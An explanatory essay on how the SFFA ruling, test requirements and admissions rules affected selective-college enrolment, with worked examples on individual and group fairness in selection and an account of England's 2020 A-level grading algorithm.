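The first class admitted after the Supreme Court's ruling entered college in autumn 2024. *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) linked 12.6 million students who had taken College Board tests to national enrolment records for 2021 to 2024. At colleges that admitted fewer than a quarter of applicants, the share of underrepresented minorities fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, or about 18%. The comparison group was mainly public universities in nine states that had already banned racial preferences.

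The largest changes were among students with high test scores. For a college-bound minority student with an SAT score of 1500, the chance of attending one of 12 top colleges, including the Ivy League, fell from 25.6% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2024. More of these students went to public universities instead, much as in California after its ban. The drop was steeper for Black students than for Hispanic students with the same scores.

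In total, about 2,800 fewer minority students and 2,150 more students from other groups attended the highly selective colleges. The loss was large relative to the size of the minority group, but the gain was spread across so many White and Asian applicants that each one's chances barely changed.

Some of the displaced students went to universities in the comparison group, so the estimated drop may be slightly too large. Brookings' *The complex ramifications of Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* reports notable gains in Black and Latino students at public flagships that had stopped considering race years earlier. These flagships had few such students left to lose and could recruit those whom private colleges now rejected.

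The government also released a new version of the federal financial aid form three months late that year, and technical faults discouraged many students from applying for aid. This probably isn't the main explanation for the drop, since it should have affected poorer students at every kind of college, but the drop was mostly among high-scoring minority students at selective ones.

Snider found a similar pattern in federal data for 2018 to 2024. At the most selective private colleges, the Black share fell by 1.8 percentage points and the Hispanic share by 1.7 relative to less selective colleges, while the White share rose by 2.0. These estimates adjust for trends that already differed between kinds of college before 2024, so that those differences are not counted as effects of the ruling.

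The two studies differ on whether selective colleges enrolled a larger share of lower-income students. Bloem and colleagues found that the share of students from lower-income neighbourhoods at highly selective colleges rose by about 1 point. They also saw signs that the top colleges had begun to favour poorer applicants. Snider found that the share of students with Pell Grants fell by 1.0 point at the most selective private colleges. The government widened eligibility for Pell Grants in 2024. If that added more recipients at less selective colleges, the share at selective ones would appear to fall by comparison even if their students' incomes hadn't changed.

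Neither study can yet measure graduation or earnings. In 2024, minority students enrolled at colleges with lower average graduation rates and earnings than the colleges similar students entered the year before. They may be less likely to graduate and may earn less as a result, but a college's average doesn't show how a particular student would have done there.

### The 2026 entrants

The newest figures come from individual colleges, and the trends differ. Muir (2026), in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*, reports numbers for Harvard, Yale and Princeton. Two articles in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education report that Black first-year enrolment fell at Duke (*Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*, 2026) and rose at Amherst (*Black First-Year Enrollments Are Up at Amherst College*, 2026).

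| College | Black share of an earlier class | Black share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 11.5% (2025) | 9.3% |
| Yale | 12% (2025) | 10% |
| Duke | 7% (2025) | 5% |
| Princeton | 5% (2025) | 8.4% |
| Amherst | 3% (2024) | 9% |

The Black share of freshmen also rose at Columbia, according to Cane (2026) in *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale*. At Johns Hopkins, only 3.1% of the new class is Black.

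Over a longer period, Harvard's Black share fell most steeply, from 18% in 2023 to 9% in 2026. Its Asian American share rose from 37% to 43.2% between 2024 and 2026. At Johns Hopkins, however, the Asian American share fell in 2026 along with the Black and Hispanic shares, as Wolfe (2026) reports in *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University*.

These percentages are hard to compare because, since 2024, Harvard has calculated them as a share of the students who state their race, instead of the whole class. In 2026, 9% didn't state it, so a reported share of 9.3% equals about 8.5% of everyone who enrolled. Some of those who left the question blank may be Black, so the true share could be higher. If more Black students stopped answering, the published share would fall even if Harvard admitted as many as before.

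Percentages also swing widely in small classes. In a class of 500, ten students amount to 2 percentage points. Education Reform Now's *What Happened to Campus Diversity Post-SFFA?* (2024) found that an unusual number of universities saw shifts in 2024, but many were no larger than in earlier years. One college's rise or fall is therefore weak evidence of the ruling's effect, whereas the national studies can average out such swings.

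Other admissions rules, such as preferences for alumni's children, may also affect enrolment. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *New Report Analyzes Post-Affirmative Action Enrollment Outcomes* describes a study of more than 3,000 institutions. Among more selective colleges, Hispanic enrolment rose after the ruling at those without an alumni preference and fell at those with one. Black enrolment didn't follow this pattern. Colleges with alumni preferences differ from the rest in many other ways, which could explain the difference in Hispanic enrolment.

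### Optional and restored test requirements

Many colleges stopped requiring the SAT or a similar test during the pandemic, and some have since brought the requirement back. Harvard did so for the class that entered in 2025, the second class admitted after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions. Applications dropped by 11%. The Black share of the class fell from 14% to 11.5%, and the Hispanic share fell by five percentage points. The ruling, the test requirement or a change in who applied could each have contributed.

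The next year's figures are inconclusive. Applications rebounded by 15% to 55,104 with the requirement still in place, but the Black share fell again and the Hispanic share barely changed.

Klasik concludes that colleges that make admissions tests optional enrol, on average, more minority students, more students from lower-income families and more women. Early adopters received many more applications, but their enrolment changed little, and gains in diversity appeared only over a longer period. These findings don't show whether the additional students graduated.

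Test scores rise with family income, so dropping a test requirement removes one obstacle for poorer applicants, but it can also remove a chance to stand out. A student who scores 1400 at a school where most students score about 1000 might withhold her score because a selective university's average is 1500, even though an admissions officer who knew her school would have been impressed. When Dartmouth restored its test requirement in 2024, it argued that disadvantaged applicants were withholding scores that would have helped them.

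A university could avoid some of this by comparing applicants' scores with those of others at their school, but the students it admits may not enrol. Klasik reports that when admissions officers receive more information about applicants' schools and neighbourhoods, they admit more students from poorly resourced backgrounds, yet enrolment stays much the same.

Harvard's figures on disadvantaged students since it restored the requirement are also mixed. Between the 2025 and 2026 classes, the share who were the first in their family to attend college fell from 20% to 17%, while the share eligible for Pell Grants stayed at 21%. Harvard had also expanded its financial aid and started working with QuestBridge, which matches high-achieving, low-income students with colleges. Those efforts may have offset part of any drop in poorer students' access that the requirement caused.

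## Group fairness and individual merit

Arguments about test requirements and racial preferences usually concern merit, but people use the word in three ways: what an applicant has already achieved, how well they will do at the university, and how much they would gain from attending. Ranking applicants by each of these can produce different orders, even within a single group.

Suppose three applicants compete for one place:

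| Applicant | School average | Chance of graduating here | Chance of graduating elsewhere | Gain from the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 92 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Omar | 88 | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Ruth | 75 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

Maya would get the place if it were awarded on past achievement, and Omar, whose best marks are in the subject he wants to study, would get it on predicted performance. Ruth, who is the least likely of the three to graduate, would get it if it went to the student who would gain the most from it.

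Selecting students by past achievement rewards work they have already done, and applicants know years ahead what they have to do. Selecting by predicted performance suits a medical school better, since patients care how good their doctors are. The choice affects who gets in, as the Danish models in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* would have turned away different students than the official ranking by grade average did.

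Placement by predicted benefit is based on gain, which critics who warn of mismatch believe is sometimes negative. Gain is the hardest of the three to measure because each student attends only one university. Selecting by gain also passes over applicants like Omar, who would graduate almost anywhere.

A university has to choose between these meanings of merit before it can work out whether a group criterion lowers the merit of the students it admits. If a reserved seat goes to Ruth instead of Maya, merit falls in the first two senses and rises in the third.

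### Two applicants who score 60

Even a university that cares only about predicted performance can't simply treat applicants with the same score alike. Suppose two applicants both score 60 on an entrance test, one from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 40. Within each group, half the variation in scores is noise from things like lucky guesses or poor sleep. The university wants to estimate each applicant's true score, the average they would get if they took the test many times.

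Someone who scores well above their group's average has probably had some good luck, so the best estimate lies part of the way back towards that average:

best prediction = group average + 0.5 × (score − group average).

For the first applicant this gives 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, and for the second 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. The second applicant would need a score of 70 to match the first applicant's prediction. Accurate prediction therefore conflicts with "same score, same treatment". It also conflicts with group parity, since it makes entry even harder for the group that already scores lower. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, three possible rules give these results:

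| Rule | Score needed, first group | Score needed, second group | Share selected, first group | Share selected, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 60 | 60 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Same prediction | 60 | 70 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Same selection rate | 60 | 50 | 16% | 16% |

The same effect may partly explain why the SAT tended to overpredict Black students' college grades. If a test is noisy and two groups differ in average preparation, using a single formula for both will overpredict the lower-scoring group's grades even when every question is fair.

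Group membership affects the prediction less when there is more evidence about each applicant. If both applicants sat a second, equally noisy test and scored 60 again, the predictions would be 56.7 and 53.3, and the gap would shrink from 5 points to 3.3.

### Whether to take scores at face value

All this assumes that the ten-point difference between the groups is real. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler and colleagues (2016) distinguish what a university wants to know about applicants, such as ability, from what it can record, such as test results. They describe two opposed views of how these are related.

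They call the first view "what you see is what you get". It holds that the records are accurate to within a small error, so two applicants who look alike on paper really are alike. They call the second view "we're all equal". It holds that the groups have the same true distribution of ability and that any gap in the records comes from how people gathered them.

On the first view, the two applicants with 60 are tied. On the second, the test understates the second group's scores by ten points, so the second applicant should have scored 70. The best prediction for her is then 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, which ranks her ahead of the first applicant, whose prediction is 55. A student from her group needs a test score of only 50 to match him. Cut points of 60 for the first group and 50 for the second also equalise selection rates, so on this view demographic parity and accurate prediction lead to the same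 rule.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is fair under both views. Treating similar records similarly is fair only if the records are accurate, while equalising groups requires the groups to be truly equal. Some criteria combine assumptions from both views. Equalised odds, for example, compares students who would pass, so it assumes that course results are accurate but allows for bias in the entrance score. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies the two views to predicting students' results and notes that they contradict each other whenever the recorded results differ between groups.

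Yeom and Tschantz (2018) point out in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* that the true quantity usually cannot be measured, so choosing between the views means making an assumption. That is right about ability in general, but a university can sometimes test the assumption for a particular score. At the New York college where Bergman and colleagues measured unwarranted disparity, nearly all of the racial gap in placement by the English test remained among students equally likely to pass the course. "We're all equal" was much closer to the truth there than taking the test at face value. The SAT results support the opposite conclusion, at least if college grades are a fair measure. Neither view suits every test, and most gaps probably reflect both flaws in the test and real differences between groups.

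### Comparing applicants in similar circumstances

The economist John Roemer offers a reason to adjust scores even if the test is accurate. He divides the causes of success into circumstances, such as parents' education, and effort, for which people are responsible. To measure effort, he compares each person only with others in the same circumstances. A student at the 90th percentile among children of parents with little schooling counts as having tried as hard as a student at the 90th percentile among the children of graduates, even if their marks are far apart.

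A score of 60 puts the first applicant in the example at the 84th percentile of his group and the second at the 98th percentile of hers. If the two groups differ only in circumstances, Roemer's method ranks her higher. Percentage plans such as the one in Texas apply a rough version of this method, with the school as the circumstance.

The method depends heavily on what counts as a circumstance. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of ways to build fairness into rankings, describes effort as everything a person is accountable for, so someone has to decide what that includes. If a family's income counts as a circumstance, perhaps a mother's illness should too, and a long enough list leaves each student with nobody to be compared with. Percentiles also don't isolate effort. In the example, half the variation within each group is noise, so some of the second applicant's apparent effort is luck.

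Roemer's view is about what people deserve, and is closest to the idea of merit as past achievement. It doesn't imply that the second applicant will do better at university. Someone who accepts it might admit her and also expect her to need extra teaching.

### When one group's scores are noisier

Scores can also be less reliable for one group than for another. Admissions staff may know what an A means at a school that sends them fifty applicants a year, but not at one that has never sent any. This can lead to unequal selection even when the groups are equally able.

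Suppose two groups both have an average true ability of 50, with a standard deviation of 8. The noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 6 in the first group and 15 in the second. The scores then have standard deviations of 10 and 17.

If a university admits everyone who scores at least 70, it takes 2% of the first group and 12% of the second. The second group's scores are more spread out, so more of its members reach 70 by luck. The pattern reverses if the university uses the score to predict ability and accounts for the noise. A score of 70 implies an expected ability of 62.8 in the first group and only 54.4 in the second. If the university admits everyone with an expected ability of at least 60, it takes 6% of the first group and 0.4% of the second.

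Equal selection rates would improve both parity and merit compared with the raw-score rule. The university would turn away members of the second group who had just reached 70 and admit members of the first group who had just missed 70 and whose expected ability is about eight points higher. Equal rates would lower the expected ability of the class compared with accurate prediction, but they would also give able members of the second group a chance they would otherwise miss because their ability is poorly measured.

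The university could avoid much of this conflict by measuring the second group better, for instance with an interview or a second test. That costs money, and it helps only if the university collects the extra evidence before it rejects people.

### Lotteries near the cut point

A cut point treats a small difference in scores as if it showed for certain which applicant is stronger. In the first example, if two applicants from the same group score 60 and 59, their predictions differ by half a point, and the higher scorer has about a 53% chance of being the stronger applicant.

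One response is to give each applicant a chance of a place equal to the probability that they deserve it. Of the two applicants who scored 60, there is about a 24% probability that the one with a prediction of 50 is stronger than the one with a prediction of 55. If they compete for one place, she gets it 24% of the time, whereas a strict ranking by prediction would never give it to her. The expected true score of whoever gets the place falls slightly, from 55 to 53.8.

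A lottery near the cut point also satisfies individual fairness, provided the odds of admission rise gradually. It would suit the 31% of applicants whose outcomes in Lee, Harvey and colleagues' ranking model depended noticeably on the random sample, since chance already partly decided those cases.

The main weakness of a lottery is that it doesn't correct for bias in test scores, only for noise. If a test scores one group ten points too low, many capable members of that group will fall below the lottery's score range. Applicants may also resent being rejected by a random draw more than being rejected because of a score, even if the score was only slightly better than random.

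### Moving the score distributions together

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, propose changing the scores themselves. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, where the cost of moving a score is the square of the distance it moves. They first find the distribution that lies closest to all the groups' distributions taken together, called the barycentre. Each group's scores then move towards it:

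adjusted score = (1 − θ) × raw score + θ × score at the same percentile of the barycentre.

The university chooses θ. Setting θ to 0 keeps the raw scores, which amounts to "what you see is what you get". Setting it to 1 gives every group the same distribution of scores, so any cut point produces demographic parity, as "we're all equal" requires. If the groups averaging 50 and 40 are the same size, the barycentre averages 45. With θ at 1, the score of 60 in the first group becomes 55 and the score of 60 in the second becomes 65. With θ at 0.5, they become 57.5 and 62.5.

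Students in the same group always keep their order, but the order of students from different groups can reverse. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme case, in which group A's scores run from 0 to 0.5, group B's run from 0.5 to 1, and a college admits the top half of all applicants. On raw scores, the college admits everyone in B and nobody in A. With θ at 1, both groups' adjusted scores run from 0.25 to 0.75, and the college admits the upper half of each group. Every admitted member of A then has a lower raw score than every rejected member of B. The best student in A and the worst in B both have raw scores of about 0.5, but their adjusted scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

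Intermediate values of θ reduce this effect. If scores are evenly spread within each group, setting θ to 0.5 gives places to a quarter of group A and three-quarters of group B. To meet the American four-fifths guideline, θ would have to be about 0.89. Unlike a quota, θ doesn't fix the number of places for each group, so a group still gets more places in a year when its applicants are stronger.

Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among all the ways to give the groups identical score distributions, theirs keeps the scores as close as possible to the originals. They count this closeness as usefulness to the college. But the main reason to choose a high θ is a belief that the raw scores are biased, and in that case staying close to them is of doubtful value. The proof does not show that the method picks the best students.

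The method also works badly for small groups. If a normally disadvantaged group happens to outscore the others, a high θ takes away part of its lead, so someone has to check the raw results first. The university must know each applicant's group, which rules out the method for race in American admissions. It must also choose θ, the share of the gap it attributes to bad measurement or unfair circumstances, and people disagree about that share.

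### For and against adjusting scores

The best case for using the score alone is that the second applicant with 60 did as well as the first. Marking her down to 50 penalises her for how other members of her group perform, while marking her up gives her credit for obstacles she may never have faced. A single cut point announced in advance avoids both problems and leaves officials little room to favour anyone.

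This argument is about past achievement, so its supporters can't also claim that the rule picks the applicants who will do best. The rule would admit her ahead of a member of the first group who scored 59 and whose predicted score is 54.5. The argument also works only if a score of 60 represents the same achievement in both groups, and nobody can assume that of a test as weak as the English placement test in New York.

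The best argument for adjustment is that it can make a ranking more accurate. An applicant who scores 60 despite poor teaching may have more ability than one who scores 60 with a private tutor. Even when adjustment doesn't improve accuracy, it can give places to the students who gain most from them, as the Texas percentage plan appears to have done.

A group average is a poor guide to any one person's obstacles. Direct measures of family income or school quality reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Adjusting scores also doesn't close any real gap in preparation, so a student who missed algebra still needs to learn it.

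Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that supporters of individual fairness and supporters of group fairness share the same principles but differ over unstated assumptions. He imagines a man who misses out on a job interview after an employer corrects its model for a bias towards men. The man objects that women with similar qualifications got interviews. Whether the employer has wronged him depends on what the qualifications measure and why men had more of them. Binns thinks that once people answer these questions, they will find few cases in which both kinds of fairness apply and still conflict.

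The case of the two applicants with 60 partly supports him. Parity and accurate prediction no longer conflict if the gap between the applicants' groups is a measurement error. But if the gap is real, the conflict remains even when everyone agrees on the facts, and the university still has to decide which kind of merit it wants.

Binns also argues that a model may count as individually fair because it treats people with the same records alike, but it still generalises from other people. Someone who believes they deserve a judgement on their own case can object to this under any of the rules discussed so far, whichever group they belong to.

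### The 2020 A-level algorithm

Many English students made that objection in August 2020. The government had cancelled school exams that March because of the pandemic. These included A-levels, which students usually take at 18 and which most university offers depend on. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to find another way to produce grades.

Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, so Ofqual wanted to standardise the grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how its algorithm did this.

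For each subject at each school, the algorithm started with the grades of the previous three years' students. It then adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in their GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16:

predicted share = past share + r × (share expected from this year's GCSEs − share expected from past students' GCSEs),

where r is lower when many students have no GCSE results on record. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past students had earned a B or better. This year's GCSE results implied 43.7% and the past students' implied 38.3%. With r at 0.89, the prediction is 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5%. The school has 35 students, so the teachers' top 17 get at least a B and the 18th gets a C. A later national adjustment could move students who were close to a boundary.

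After the ranking, nothing else about an individual student mattered, and their own GCSE results affected only the prediction for the whole school. In the same example, four of 89 past students had failed, so the algorithm gave the student ranked last a fail, whatever grade the teachers had proposed. At a school where nobody had recently earned an A*, an exceptional student could rank first and still not get one. According to Ofqual's *GCSE and A level consultation outcomes and autumn exam series proposals*, the regulator also decided not to reflect trends of improvement because it saw a risk of unfairness. A school whose results had improved each year therefore got no credit for the improvement.

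This resembles the example of the two applicants, with the school as the group. Equally able students at a strong school and a weak one could get different grades because of other people's results. Ofqual had received warnings about this. Emails released under freedom-of-information law and reported by John Dickens in *Schools Week* (2021) include an objection that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit".

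The algorithm lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers had proposed. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and it raised 2.2%. Many of the reductions were probably right, given how generous the teachers had been, but nobody could tell which ones. Ofqual wrote "We will never know" about students who thought they would have done better in an exam.

Results for large groups, meanwhile, looked much like those of earlier years. In the 30 subjects that Ofqual compared, the shares of grades at A or above were:

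| Students | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Men | 23.4% | 23.6% |
| White | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Asian | 21.1% | 22.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 17.7% |

Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It had aimed to keep existing gaps between groups the same, and by that standard the algorithm did well. But a school's past results reflect its mix of students, so a method that repeats those results will tend to keep group averages steady. Those averages don't show whether the right individuals got the grades. If one student wrongly loses an A and another from the same group wrongly gains one, the group's share of As stays the same.

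Ofqual's accuracy tests had a similar limitation, because they assumed that the ranking of students was correct. On 2019 data, the method came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in a subject. But even a one-grade error could lose a student a university place.

There was a visible difference between types of school, which came partly from a rule about small classes. Predictions from a handful of past students are unreliable, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades there. It combined the number of students this year with the number in the past data, using

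H = 1 / (0.5 / students this year + 0.5 / past students).

If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the algorithm set their grades. Between 5 and 15, the school's results were a blend of the two. For a class of 6 with 18 past students, H was 9 and the teachers' grades had a weight of 60%.

Each part of this rule is statistically sensible, but it meant that students in small classes still benefited from generous teacher grades, while students in large classes did not. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes by this measure, the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 points above in maths. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at fee-paying independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to teach larger classes. Ofqual noted that changes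 by type of school vary in any year. Its comparisons by sex and ethnicity would not have shown this difference.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), which takes its title from the protests, accepts that a regulator may correct teachers' grades using the past relationship between grades and exam results at a school. It objects to making individual grades follow a school's record so closely when a grade is supposed to show individual achievement. The algorithm could have made a reasonable forecast of each school's results and still have been the wrong way to grade individual students.

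Ofqual withdrew the results four days after publishing them. Students received their teachers' grades unless the algorithm's were higher, and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised. Ofqual conceded in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the approach "did not command public confidence". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reports that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods. Regulators there also abandoned them, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes publication of OSR review*.

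The replacement brought back the problem Ofqual had set out to solve. The share of grades at A or above rose from 27.6% under the algorithm to at least 37.7% under the teachers' grades, and students whose teachers had graded strictly were now at a disadvantage to those whose teachers had graded leniently.
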